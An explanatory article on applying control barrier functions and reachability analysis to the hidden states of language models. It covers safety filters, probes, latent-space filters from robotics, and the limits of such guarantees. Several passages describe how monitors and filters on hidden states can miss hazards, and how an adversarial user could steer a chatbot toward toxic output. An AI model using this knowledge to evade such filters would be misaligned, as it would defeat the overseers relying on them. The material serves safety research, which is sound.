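# Control-theoretic safety methods for the hidden states of large language models

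## Hidden states, safe sets and safety filters

Control-theoretic safety methods for large language models adapt a technique from robotics. To keep a robot or car safe, an engineer defines a set of acceptable states, called the safe set, and adds a safety filter, which corrects any action that would take the machine out of that set. Since 2023, researchers have tried the same approach on language models. For a language model, the state is a vector it computes while writing, called a hidden state. The safe set is a region of vectors associated with harmless text, and the filter corrects the vector before the model picks its next word.

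Applying control theory to a language model involves treating the model as a dynamical system, meaning a system whose current state determines its next state, perhaps with some randomness. Most of the main papers date from 2025 and 2026, and they tend to be written for readers who know both machine learning and control theory. Few readers do, so both fields need an introduction.

### Inside a language model

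A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer changes each token's vector slightly, using information from the vectors at earlier positions. The resulting vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. A model with seven or eight billion parameters typically has around thirty layers and hidden states with about four thousand entries.

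A hidden state carries information about much more than its own token. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) write it as h(s) in *Barrier Steering*, a paper that applies robotics methods to language models, where s is the user's query and every token of the response so far. The word "mix" starts out as the same vector in a bread recipe and in instructions for a poison, but a few layers up the vectors differ because the surrounding text differs.

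After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the latest position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It draws one token, appends it to the text and runs again. A 200-token response therefore produces a path of 200 hidden states at each layer. The draw is usually random, so the same prompt can lead to different paths. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models that supervise physical control systems, Du and Chan (2026) count this randomness and the model's discrete token output among the properties that distinguish a language model from a conventional supervisory component.

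Researchers can read properties off hidden states with a probe, which is a small classifier. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum:

b(h) = w·h + c

Researchers train a probe on hidden states from texts that people or other programs have labelled safe or unsafe. They fit the weights w and the constant c so that the score is positive for the safe examples and negative for the unsafe ones. The hidden states with a score of zero form a flat boundary between the two groups. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network gives a curved boundary. Probes take little compute to run. Tran and colleagues point out that a classifier that judges finished text is often a second language model, which needs its own compute, whereas a probe uses vectors that the first model has already computed.

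A probe only detects. Steering goes further and changes the hidden states during generation, while the model's weights stay as they were. In its simplest form the researcher picks a direction v that seems to correspond to some property, such as a tendency to refuse, and adds a multiple of it at a chosen layer:

h_new = h + k v

The later layers then continue from the altered vector. Tran and colleagues object that this fixed push applies the same direction in every context, including those where nothing was wrong, and may make the model worse at ordinary tasks. It would be better to push only when the hidden state is heading toward an unsafe region, and only as far as necessary. Control engineers have worked on that problem for decades, though for machines whose equations they know.

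### States, constraints and safe sets

The state x of a machine is the list of quantities that, together with its controls, settle what happens next. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial on this branch of control theory, use a small car on a race track. Its state has five entries: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. The control input u has two, a forward acceleration of at most 1 metre per second squared in either direction and an angular acceleration. Most of the theory below assumes that the equations of motion have the form

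x' = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x' is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is the drift (what the system does with no input) and g(x) describes how the input affects that rate. For the car, the drift is motion along its heading at its current speed, and the input changes the speed and the turning rate.

The designer also has to define failure. For the car, failure means leaving the track or driving slower than 0.1 or faster than 1.5 metres per second. The states that are not failures form what Wang and colleagues call the constraint set, but from some of them failure is unavoidable. For example, a car ten centimetres from the edge of the track and heading straight at it at 1.5 metres per second is still in the constraint set. It will cross the edge in less than a tenth of a second, which is too little time to turn away, and braking to its minimum speed would take 1.4 seconds. A safe set has to exclude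 such states. Every state in it satisfies the constraints, and from every state in it some sequence of inputs keeps the system in the set.

The usual way to describe a safe set is to find a function b of the state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside:

S = {x : b(x) ≥ 0}

After fixing a controller, the designer has to prove that S is forward invariant, which means that a system that starts inside S stays inside S. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), an overview of the theory and its applications, defines a system as safe with respect to a set if the set is forward invariant.

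Checking that directly would require following infinitely many trajectories. An older result shows that checking the boundary of S is enough. Ames and colleagues trace it to Nagumo (1942), *Über die Lage der Integralkurven gewöhnlicher Differentialgleichungen*, and note that others rediscovered it around 1970. Let b' be the rate at which b changes as the system moves. For a system without inputs, S is forward invariant exactly when b' ≥ 0 at every boundary point, meaning that the motion there runs along the boundary or points inward. With inputs, it is enough that at each boundary point some available input makes b' ≥ 0.

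Nagumo's theorem requires that the gradient ∇b, which points in the direction where b rises fastest, not vanish on the boundary. For example, if b(x) = x³, the safe set is all x ≥ 0. If the system moves left at constant speed, x' = −1, the chain rule gives b' = −3x². At the boundary point x = 0, the gradient 3x² is zero, so b' is zero whatever the system's velocity. The test b' ≥ 0 therefore passes there, but the system still leaves the safe set.

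Published theorems have missed this. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) introduced a way to prove that a system never passes from a set of starting states to a set of unsafe ones. The certificate is a function B, with the opposite sign to b, that is positive on the unsafe set, zero or negative on the starting states, and not increasing wherever B = 0. The proof assumes that B, which starts at or below zero, cannot then rise above it, so the system never reaches the unsafe set. But with B = −x³ and x' = −1, all three requirements hold for a system that travels from the starting state 1 to the unsafe state −1. A stricter version in the same paper, in which B may not increase at any state, excludes this counterexample. Ames and colleagues acknowledge a similar omission in an earlier theorem of their own. Anyone who learns b from data,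 as the language-model papers do, also has to check the gradient.

### The barrier condition

Nagumo's condition constrains the system only at the boundary of the safe set. A controller that relies on it alone can wait until the state reaches the boundary and then has to change course abruptly. Requiring b' ≥ 0 everywhere, as earlier definitions in effect did, is too strict because it forbids any movement towards the boundary, however distant. Under such a rule, a car could never get closer to the car in front.

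Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the compromise that most later work uses. The value of b may fall, but no faster than in proportion to what is left of it:

b' ≥ −α b(x)

The constant α is positive. (The general theory allows any strictly increasing function that is zero at zero, but a constant multiple is the common choice, and the one Tran and colleagues make for language models.) Far inside the safe set b is large, so the condition permits rapid movement towards the edge. As b shrinks, the permitted rate shrinks with it. At the boundary b is zero, and the condition turns into Nagumo's. A system that obeys it at all times satisfies

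b(x(t)) ≥ b(x(0)) e^(−αt)

and the right-hand side never reaches zero if it starts above zero.

By the chain rule, b' splits into a part due to the drift and a part due to the input. A function b is a control barrier function, or barrier function for short, if at every state at least one available input u satisfies

∇b(x)·f(x) + ∇b(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α b(x)

Ames and colleagues state that if b is a barrier function whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary of the safe set, then any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the inequality keeps the system in the set. Conversely, if the set is closed and bounded and α may be a general increasing function, then b is a barrier function on that set whenever some controller can keep the system inside it. The inequality also helps the system recover when noise or a modelling error pushes it out of the set. Outside the set b is negative, so the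 right-hand side is positive and b must rise, which moves the system back towards the set.

Control theorists had long used a related tool, the Lyapunov function. It measures how far a system is from a target state, and because it decreases along every trajectory, the system must settle at the target. A barrier function guarantees only that the system stays inside a region, within which it can move freely.

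### The safety filter

A barrier condition turns into a working device once there is something for it to correct. Suppose that another controller, built for performance with no thought of safety, proposes an input u₀. A safety filter leaves u₀ alone if it satisfies the barrier condition and otherwise replaces it with the nearest input that does:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇b(x)·f(x) + ∇b(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α b(x)

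This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that minimises a squared distance subject to constraints that are linear in the unknown. In their 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues demonstrated the approach in simulation on adaptive cruise control, where the driver's chosen speed may exceed that of the car ahead. The following distance is a hard constraint, so the car departs from the chosen speed when it can't satisfy both.

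With a single constraint and no limits on the input, nobody needs to run an optimiser. Write a = g(x)ᵀ∇b(x) for the direction in the space of inputs that raises b fastest, and c = −α b(x) − ∇b(x)·f(x) for the level the input has to reach. The constraint is then a·u ≥ c, and the inputs that satisfy it fill one side of a flat boundary, a half-space. If u₀ is already on the right side, the answer is u₀. If it falls short, the nearest acceptable input lies straight across the boundary, in the direction a, at a distance that makes up the shortfall exactly. One formula covers both cases:

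u* = u₀ + max(0, (c − a·u₀) / ‖a‖²) a

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of this form in a filter for a simplified mathematical model of a language model. The formula is appealing there because it needs only a few inner products once the gradient is available, whereas a general-purpose solver works poorly on a control input of several thousand dimensions.

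The formula fails when a is zero, because the input then has no immediate effect on b and no correction will help. Limits on the input can also rule out a correction, since the half-space of safe inputs may lie entirely outside them. Wang and colleagues name these control bounds as the main complication in designing barrier functions. The proof also covers only the equations and the function b that the designer wrote down. Singh and colleagues say that their guarantees are about their model and their toxicity score, "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM".

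### A robot and a wall

A robot on a straight line shows the whole mechanism with numbers small enough to check by hand. Its position is x, its input u is its speed, and a wall stands at 10. There is no drift, so the dynamics are x' = u. Take b(x) = 10 − x, the distance to the wall, and α = 0.5. Since b' = −u, the barrier condition reads −u ≥ −0.5(10 − x), or

u ≤ 0.5 (10 − x)

At x = 8 the robot's planner outputs a speed of 3, and the filter reduces it to the limit of 0.5 × 2 = 1. The closed-form solution gives the same answer: with a = −1 and c = −1, the plan gives a·u₀ = −3, so the shortfall is 2 and u* = 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. At x = 2 the limit is 4, so the filter would leave a speed of 3 unchanged. It reduces that speed only once x exceeds 4.

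From x = 8 onward the robot moves at the permitted limit, which falls as the wall gets nearer. The gap shrinks at a rate of half its own size, so after t seconds it is 2e^(−0.5t):

| Seconds | Position | Distance to wall | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9.26 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 9.73 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 9.96 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The distance keeps falling and never reaches zero. The robot gets as close as anyone might want without touching the wall.

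A larger α delays intervention while the robot is on the safe side. With α = 2, the speed limit at x = 8 is 4, so the robot keeps its speed of 3 until it is 1.5 from the wall and then slows much more sharply. Past the wall, a larger α requires a faster return. If a disturbance puts the robot at x = 11, then b = −1, and the condition requires it to back up at a speed of at least 0.5 with α = 0.5, or at least 2 with α = 2.

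The example also implicitly assumes that the filter acts continuously. If the filter instead acts once per second and holds the speed constant in between, the gap halves at every step, from 2 to 1 to 0.5, and the robot is still safe. But if it acts only every three seconds, the robot travels at speed 1 for three seconds and ends up at 11, one unit past the wall, because the formula's result was correct when calculated but was held for too long.

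### Backward reachable tubes

The robot in the example can stop instantly, which real machines cannot. If it instead has mass, the input is its acceleration. With braking limited to 1 unit per second squared, it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop from speed v. At x = 8 with speed 2, it needs exactly 2 units and stops at the wall. At the same position with speed 3, it needs 4.5 units but the wall is only 2 units away, so no controller can prevent the collision, even though the robot has not hit anything yet.

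States like this one make up the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the system will enter the failure set within a given horizon, whatever the controller does. Under full braking, the robot at x = 8 with speed 3 hits the wall after about 0.76 seconds, so it is in the one-second tube but not the half-second tube. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, distinguish the tube from the backward reachable set, which contains the states that lead to failure at exactly the end of the horizon. The tube is more useful for safety because the backward reachable set can omit states from which the system enters the failure set and leaves it before the horizon ends. They also include a disturbance, a second input that works against the controller in the worst possible way. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026)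 uses the simpler definition without a disturbance.

Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, gave the method for computing such tubes its modern form. (They wrote "reachable set" for what later authors call a tube.) In their air traffic example, failure means that two aircraft come within five miles of each other horizontally, the separation the US Federal Aviation Administration requires. The tube extends many miles ahead of an aircraft and hardly at all behind it, since aircraft only fly forwards.

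The computation goes through a safety value function. Let l(x) be the current safety score, for instance the distance to the wall. The value V(x) is the lowest score that the system will reach in the future if the controller does as well as it possibly can. For the robot with mass, driving towards the wall, and a horizon long enough for it to stop,

V = 10 − x − v²/2

At x = 8 and v = 3 this gives −2.5, so even with full braking from now on, the robot would end up 2.5 units past the wall. The tube consists of all states where V is negative. The states where V is zero or positive form the largest safe set over that horizon, so Wang and colleagues treat V as a certificate alongside barrier functions.

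The heavier robot also shows why a measure of distance alone may not work as a barrier function. With b = 10 − x as before, b' = −v, which does not contain the input. The quantity a is therefore zero, and the filter cannot change b' by adjusting the input. The value function avoids this problem because it includes the speed. Under full braking, V stays constant while the robot moves forwards, so some input always satisfies Nagumo's condition.

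A filter built on V can let the planned action through until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, then switch to the safest available action. Wang and colleagues describe this as the least restrictive kind of filter in principle, but say the system may jerk back and forth if the planner keeps driving it to the edge. A filter built on the barrier condition starts correcting earlier and does so more smoothly.

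Reachability is hard to compute for systems with many state variables. The standard method solves a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, on a grid that covers the whole state space, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Mitchell and colleagues reported in 2005 that systems with up to three dimensions ran fast enough for interactive use, while four or five were slow but feasible. With 100 points along each axis, five dimensions need ten billion points, and a hidden state with four thousand entries would need 10^8000. For high-dimensional systems, Wang and colleagues recommend training a neural network to approximate the certificate. That makes the computation possible, but the network only estimates V, so a state it scores as safe may lie inside the tube.

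## From robot states to hidden states: what carries over

In the examples so far, failure was easy to define, because computing the distance to a wall takes one subtraction. Many other failures have no such formula. A robot that lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end will spill them, but no engineer can write an equation for how the bag folds and where each sweet rolls. Roboticists therefore applied the safety filter to learned vectors instead of physical quantities. The states of language models are already learned vectors, and they raise many of the same problems.

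### Safety filters over learned states

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter on a world model, a neural network that learns from recorded images and actions to predict what happens next. Its encoder turns a camera image into a vector z, called the latent state, and its transition model predicts the next latent state z' from z and an action a. The researchers then trained a classifier l(z) on labelled images, so that its score is positive for safe scenes and negative for failures. This score takes the place of the distance to the wall in the safety value function:

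V(z) = min { l(z), max over a of V(z') }

As before, V is the lowest score the robot will get from then on if it acts as well as it can, but the world model now predicts what follows each action. The latent state in the simulations has 544 entries, far too many for a grid, so a network trained on trajectories from the world model approximates V. At run time, the filter predicts the result of the proposed action and substitutes a safer action if V at the predicted state is too low.

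They first compared this filter with an exact solution on a simulated car with only three state variables. From 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable, the filter that used images avoided it 240 times, and a learned filter with access to the true state avoided it 246 times. In a second simulation, a robot had to pull a block from between two others without toppling them. In one 28-step recording, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at the last step, when they lay flat. The filter had thus learned an approximate backward reachable tube from labelled images of the failure itself.

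For a real robot arm, the team trained the filter on 1,300 recordings of a bag of Skittles, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. A controller that had learned to grip the bag by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder matched the M&Ms bags to the Skittles bags, while the transition model had no data on how the M&Ms bags move.

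Predictions outside the training data can go badly wrong without any warning. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car that enters a region missing from the data, where the world model predicts that the car will reappear somewhere safe. They train several predictors of the next latent state and measure how much they disagree, which gives a number u. The safety score becomes

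min { l(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant and ε a threshold set on held-out data, so that a prediction with too much disagreement counts as a failure. In a simulated task with stacked blocks, the robot failed in 41% of runs without a filter, in 30% with the earlier filter and in 20% with the new one. The new filter also overrode about 38% of actions, against 7% for the earlier one, and 8% of runs timed out, against 1%. Seo and colleagues say that their statistical guarantee covers the calibration of the uncertainty threshold, not the safety of the whole system. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, take a different signal. They compare each prediction with the latent state that the next observation produces, and make the filter more cautious when the two differ.

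All these filters switch between the planned action and a backup. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found that existing value functions were unsuitable for the smoother corrections of a barrier function. They proved that the steepness of V is linked to that of l. If the classifier's score jumps at the edge of the failure set, V may jump too, and its gradient is then of little use to a filter. After they trained for smoother scores, robots completed twice as many tasks as with switching filters. Probes on language models also start out as classifiers, so even an accurate probe can make a poor barrier function.

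### What a latent state can leave out

A filter can react only to what the latent state contains. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) distinguish two ways information can be missing. A colour camera cannot measure a pan's temperature, so the robot cannot tell when the pan is overheating. A spill is visible once it happens, but the robot cannot predict it from images that don't show whether the bottle is full.

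The encoder can also discard things that are plainly visible. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) steered a simulated ball through a maze that contained one block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push caused a collision in one scene and was safe in the other. A filter on the latent state of an ordinary world model made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. When they added safety labels to the world model's training, the filter told 10% of the pairs apart. With a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels, it told 86% apart.

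They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of hazardous actions, and all three met that target on average. But the filter on the ordinary latent state accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused, while the one with the separate encoder accepted 3%. A filter can therefore meet its overall target and still miss far more hazards of one kind. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) goes further and constructs a system whose latent model is exact and always indicates safety while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. No monitor that uses only the latent state can detect this. The paper's positive result requires the discarded part of the dynamics to die out by itself, and even then the filter needs a safety margin for the differences that the encoder removes.

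A language model's hidden state also comes from a network trained mainly to predict. It keeps information that helps predict text, and whether that includes everything relevant to safety has to be measured.

### A language model as a controlled system

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, gave an early formulation of a language model as a system that someone can steer. (Paulo Tabuada is also a co-author of the 2019 overview of barrier functions.) Their state is the window of the last C tokens that the model can use. At each step the oldest token drops out, the others move up by one, and the model supplies a new one:

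x(t+1) = F(x(t)) + n(t)

The noise n(t) stands for the random draw and affects only the newest position. In a conversation, the user's words are the input u, so the state follows x(k+1) = F(x(k), u(k)), where each step k is one exchange.

Control theorists call a system controllable if suitable inputs can bring it to any chosen state. Soatto and colleagues ask whether a user can bring a chatbot to any chosen meaning, where a meaning is a class of sentences that a given classifier treats as equivalent. They argue that a user can do this with a well-trained model, so a skilled adversary could steer it to toxic output. The designer can respond with another input, such as an added instruction. The ideal safeguard would delay the adversary's arrival at toxic sentences for as long as possible while changing harmless conversations as little as possible. Soatto and colleagues liken this to obstacle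 avoidance in robotics and mention barrier methods as a candidate.

Soatto and colleagues don't solve that problem, and they expect no tractable solution for current models without further assumptions, such as linear dynamics. Their controllability result also assumes that the model's map from meanings to meanings is invertible with high probability. They call this assumption the most fragile part of their analysis and say it can't yet be tested. Their experiments instead examine whether language models can judge complete sentences. The lasting contribution is the formulation, which lets control engineers ask their usual questions about a chatbot.

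### Three clocks

In this literature, a time step can mean one layer, one token or one turn of a dialogue. *Chaos in reason* (2026) calls the path of one token through the layers vertical and the path from token to token at a fixed layer horizontal. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) instead lists depth, training and generation. Training matters less here because steering does not change the weights.

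| Clock | State | Control input | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Hidden states of all positions at the current layer | A vector added at that layer | No randomness; only errors in the controller's approximation of the layers |
| Tokens | The model's stored record of the text so far | A vector added to the hidden states, or a change to the token probabilities | The random draw of the next token |
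| Dialogue turns | The conversation so far | An added instruction, or a blocked or rewritten reply | The user's next message and the randomness of the reply |

If each layer counts as a time step, a trajectory lasts about thirty steps, and the dynamics change at every step because each layer has its own weights. A safe set at layer 10 is generally not a safe set at layer 20, so a controller that acts at several layers needs a description of the target region for each one. The dynamics are deterministic, however, so the same input and correction give the same result, apart from hardware rounding.

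The same transition rule applies at every token, but the model samples a token between the filter's correction and its effect on the next state. A filter that adds a vector to the hidden state changes the token probabilities but does not control which token is sampled. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) instead treats the sampled token as the action, so the next state follows deterministically. This formulation suits a filter that can reject tokens after sampling.

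When time is counted in conversation turns, Soatto and colleagues at first treat the user as the controller. If a safety filter is added, the filter becomes the controller and the user becomes a disturbance, possibly a hostile one, which resembles the worst-case disturbance of Bansal and colleagues. Because one step contains an entire reply, a conversation can go from harmless to harmful in a single step.

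### The exact state and its one-vector substitute

The exact state of a running language model, meaning everything about the past that affects its future, is the key-value cache. At every layer, the model computes a key vector and a value vector for each token and stores them in this cache to avoid computing them again. When a new token arrives, the model compares it with the stored keys to weight each earlier token, then mixes the stored values using those weights. Earlier tokens influence later ones only through these vectors, so the cache and a new token are enough to compute the updated cache and the probabilities for the token after it. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the cache is an exact internal state of the system.

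If nobody steers the model, the text can serve as the state just as well as the cache, because the cache can be recomputed from it. Steering breaks this equivalence because a vector added at layer 15 changes the keys and values stored for that token at all later layers. These changes stay in the cache and affect every later token, even if the filter never acts again. Corrections therefore accumulate, and a controller that models only their effect on the current token misses their effect on later ones.

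The cache is also very large and grows with each token. In a model with 32 layers whose keys and values have 1,024 entries each, every token adds about 65,500 numbers. After a thousand tokens, the state has about 65 million entries, compared with about four thousand for a single hidden state. Barrier functions and value functions are normally defined on a state space of fixed dimension. Padding the cache to its maximum length fixes the dimension but makes the space even larger. Most methods therefore use one vector, usually the hidden state of the newest token at a chosen layer.

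*Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) treats the cache as the memory that governs future predictions and the final-layer vector as a summary of the current step. That vector exactly determines the probabilities of the next token, but not what comes after it. Suppose one user writes "When I type 'go', print a poem", another writes the same message but asks for instructions for a poison, and the model answers "OK" to both. The final-layer vectors after "OK" could be almost identical, because in both cases the model is about to end its turn. The difference between the requests remains in the cache and matters only once the user types "go". These two conversations correspond to the maze with the block in two positions. A vector from a middle layer might hold more of the request, but it is not guaranteed to.

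Proofs of forward invariance assume that the next state depends only on the current state and input. This assumption fails if the state is a single vector, because the same vector can lead to different next states under different caches. A guarantee then has to cover the worst cache compatible with the vector, which may make the filter intervene far too often. The alternative is to make a claim about averages over some collection of texts, but an average can conceal hazards like those the block caused in the maze.

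### Which assumptions survive

The theory of barrier functions and reachability was developed for machines such as robots, but some of its assumptions fit a language model better than a robot.

| Assumption | Robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics | Roughly. Mechanics supplies the equations, but friction, loads and contact cause errors. | Exactly, for anyone who has the weights, but not in the convenient form f(x) + g(x)u. Controllers use approximations, for example that layers respond almost linearly to small changes. On the turn clock the user's behaviour is unknown. |
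| State fully observed | Seldom. Sensors are noisy and some quantities have no sensor. | Yes, in principle. Software can read the whole cache without noise, though most filters use one vector. |
| Smooth continuous time | Mostly. Motion is continuous except at impacts, and the controller samples it many times a second. | No. Layers and tokens come in whole steps, and each draw is a jump. Some proofs replace the model with an idealised continuous-time transformer. |
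| Bounded actuators | Yes. Motors and brakes have fixed limits. | No hard limit, since software can add a vector of any length. Large additions can ruin the text, so the limit is one of quality. |
| Safe set given by physics | Yes for collisions and speed limits, no for spills. | No. Researchers learn it from labelled text, and nobody has a complete specification of harm. |

The differences in the first two rows give language models an advantage over robots. A program can copy the cache, generate ten continuations, check where they lead and return to the starting point, whereas an engineer can't copy a skidding car to try ten ways of braking and keep the best one. Soatto and colleagues suggest using such forward simulation to estimate the probability that a conversation turns toxic. It takes extra compute, because the model has to generate text that it then discards, but it needs no separate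 world model and so avoids the error a learned one would introduce.

A filter on hidden states has no actuator limit, so it can always make its correction as large as the formula requires. This helps less than it seems to, because a correction that moves the hidden state far from anything in the training data may change the probe's score without changing the text in the intended way. A robot's brakes work as specified up to their limit, but there is no specification for how far a hidden state can be moved before this problem begins.

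The last row matters most for how much a guarantee can assure. Even in robotics, researchers gave up a physically defined safe set when they began working on spills, and Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy say that any assurance from their method would hold only for the robot's own representation of the world. Their filter can also protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, so the model's training data must include failures. Soatto and colleagues similarly conclude that a model must have been exposed to plenty of toxic text before a classifier built on it can recognise such text reliably. In both fields, the safe set is therefore unreliable for cases that the examples don't cover.

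Tran and colleagues call the same learned function a classifier when it separates safe hidden states from unsafe ones, a constraint when it controls generation, and a barrier function when it appears in the barrier condition. Calling it a barrier function does not prove that some available input satisfies that condition at every state.

### Steps that nobody can shorten

Continuous time is the failed assumption whose effect is easiest to calculate. When the filter acted once per second, the robot without mass was safe with α = 0.5, but it is not safe with α = 3. At x = 8 the barrier condition permits any speed up to 3 × 2 = 6, so the filter does not change a planned speed of 3, and one second later the robot is at x = 11, past the wall at 10.

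With steps of length Δ, the condition guarantees only

b(next) ≥ (1 − αΔ) b(now)

With α = 3 and Δ = 1 the factor is −2, so a gap of 2 may become an overshoot of 4. The robot is safe as long as αΔ is at most 1. A robotics engineer can get there by running the filter more often: at ten times a second, αΔ is 0.3. A language model offers no tenth of a token, so the designer has to change the condition instead. The discrete-time version refers directly to the next state:

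b(next) ≥ (1 − γ) b(now), with γ between 0 and 1

If b starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative. For the wall, this gives u ≤ γ(10 − x). Even with γ = 1, the robot at x = 8 can move at a speed of at most 2, which takes it exactly to the wall.

The drawback is that b(next) depends on the input through the whole map from one state to the next. For a language model this map is nonlinear, so the filter loses the linear constraint that made its one-line formula possible. A common remedy is to estimate b(next) from the gradient at the current state, but this can fail when b is curved. For example, the function b(x) = 100 − x² also has its boundary at 10. At x = 8 its value is 36 and its slope is −16, so the linear estimate with γ = 1 allows a speed of 36/16 = 2.25. The robot ends up at 10.25, outside the safe set. A probe with a curved boundary has the same problem, so the designer has to add a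 margin or run the step and check the result. Checking is at least easy in software, which can undo a bad step.

Reachability adapts more easily because the recursion for V given earlier already advances in steps and needs no derivatives. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy assume only that the dynamics are bounded, whereas the continuous-time theory requires a form of smoothness.

Random sampling remains a difficulty for both approaches when each time step is one token. Standard sampling gives every token in the vocabulary a nonzero probability, so if any token would take the state out of the safe set, adding a vector before the draw cannot make the set strictly invariant. The filter has to exclude such tokens, check the state after the draw, or offer only a probabilistic guarantee. The risk also accumulates over a response. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of taking the state out of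 the safe set, the state has about an 18% chance of leaving at some point in a 200-token response.

### The case for formal control theory

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He objects that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or compare. He also sees no agreed way to describe where in a system each safeguard acts or how safeguards affect one another. To address the second problem, he proposes the Alignment Control Stack, a scheme of ten layers (levels of description, not network layers) that runs from physical hardware through training and model behaviour to multi-agent systems and regulation. For each layer, researchers would specify the state, the measurable signals and the available controls. They could then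 ask, for instance, whether poor training data undermines a filter on the model's output.

A toy example joins two levels. The state is the vector of model weights w, the input u is the update that the training algorithm applies, and a safety score y depends on the weights:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = c·w(t) + noise

Standard methods can then keep y close to a target, such as a low toxicity score. The example assumes, however, that the vector c is known and that toxicity is a linear function of the weights. Perrier presents this as the simplest possible stand-in, and it is a fair illustration, but finding anything that could serve as c is most of the work. Filters on hidden states present the same difficulty, because the function b is hard to obtain even though the formulas are short.

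Perrier anticipates the objection that formal methods are infeasible for such large and nonlinear systems. He replies that stochastic control can work with uncertainty and aim for a high probability of safety rather than an absolute guarantee. This approach suits analyses that treat each generated token as a time step, because sampling rules out most absolute guarantees. Perrier concedes that his assignment of methods to levels is incomplete and that the right choice depends heavily on context.

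A survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), *When control meets large language models*, divides the field into three parts. In the first, language models help engineers design controllers. In the second, control methods steer language models through better prompts, edits to the weights or changes to hidden states. The third treats the language model itself as a dynamical system and includes architectures such as Mamba, whose structure comes from the state-space equations of control theory. Filters on hidden states belong to the second part but also depend on the third, because proving invariance requires a model of how the state changes.

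Nosrati and colleagues trace the connection back to the cybernetics of the 1940s and describe training on human feedback as a control loop, with people's judgements as the error signal. They see rapid convergence since 2023 but call the field fragmented and without a unified framework. Even the choice of state varies. Soatto and colleagues use a window of tokens, others use the cache, and most filters use one vector from one layer, so a theorem proved for one of these systems does not automatically hold for another.

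## How models represent harm and refusal, and the interventions built on this

Most candidates for the function b, which separates safe hidden states from unsafe ones, come from interpretability research, the study of what the vectors inside a model encode. This research also produced interventions that are simpler than barrier methods, and a control method has to outperform them to justify its added complexity.

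### Concepts as directions

Much of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a high-level concept as a direction in the space of hidden states. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites linear representations of places and dates, and a "truth direction" that lets a simple probe tell true statements from false ones on many topics. One condition in the formal definition, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) takes from Park and colleagues (2024), is that moving a hidden state h along the direction v makes the concept more probable:

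P(concept | h + k v) > P(concept | h), for positive k

This condition is about steering, whereas a probe needs a flat boundary between the hidden states where the concept is present and those where it is absent. Either property can hold without the other. For example, a probe may detect a feature that usually accompanies the concept but has no influence on what the model writes.

The hypothesis also leaves open how to measure distance, which matters for any filter that looks for the nearest safe state. For example, if hidden states had only two entries, the current one were (0, 0), and a probe counted a state as safe when its entries added up to at least 2, the nearest safe state would be (1, 1). Multiplying the first entry of every final-layer hidden state by ten and dividing the matching entry of every vocabulary token's vector by ten would leave the model's output the same, because the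 model computes its token probabilities from the products of these entries. But the nearest safe state, converted back to the old units, would now be about (0.02, 1.98).

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the standard training objective does not determine the Euclidean inner product, although Euclidean geometry sometimes reflects meaning reasonably well. Training therefore does not justify a designer's choice to minimise Euclidean distance. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

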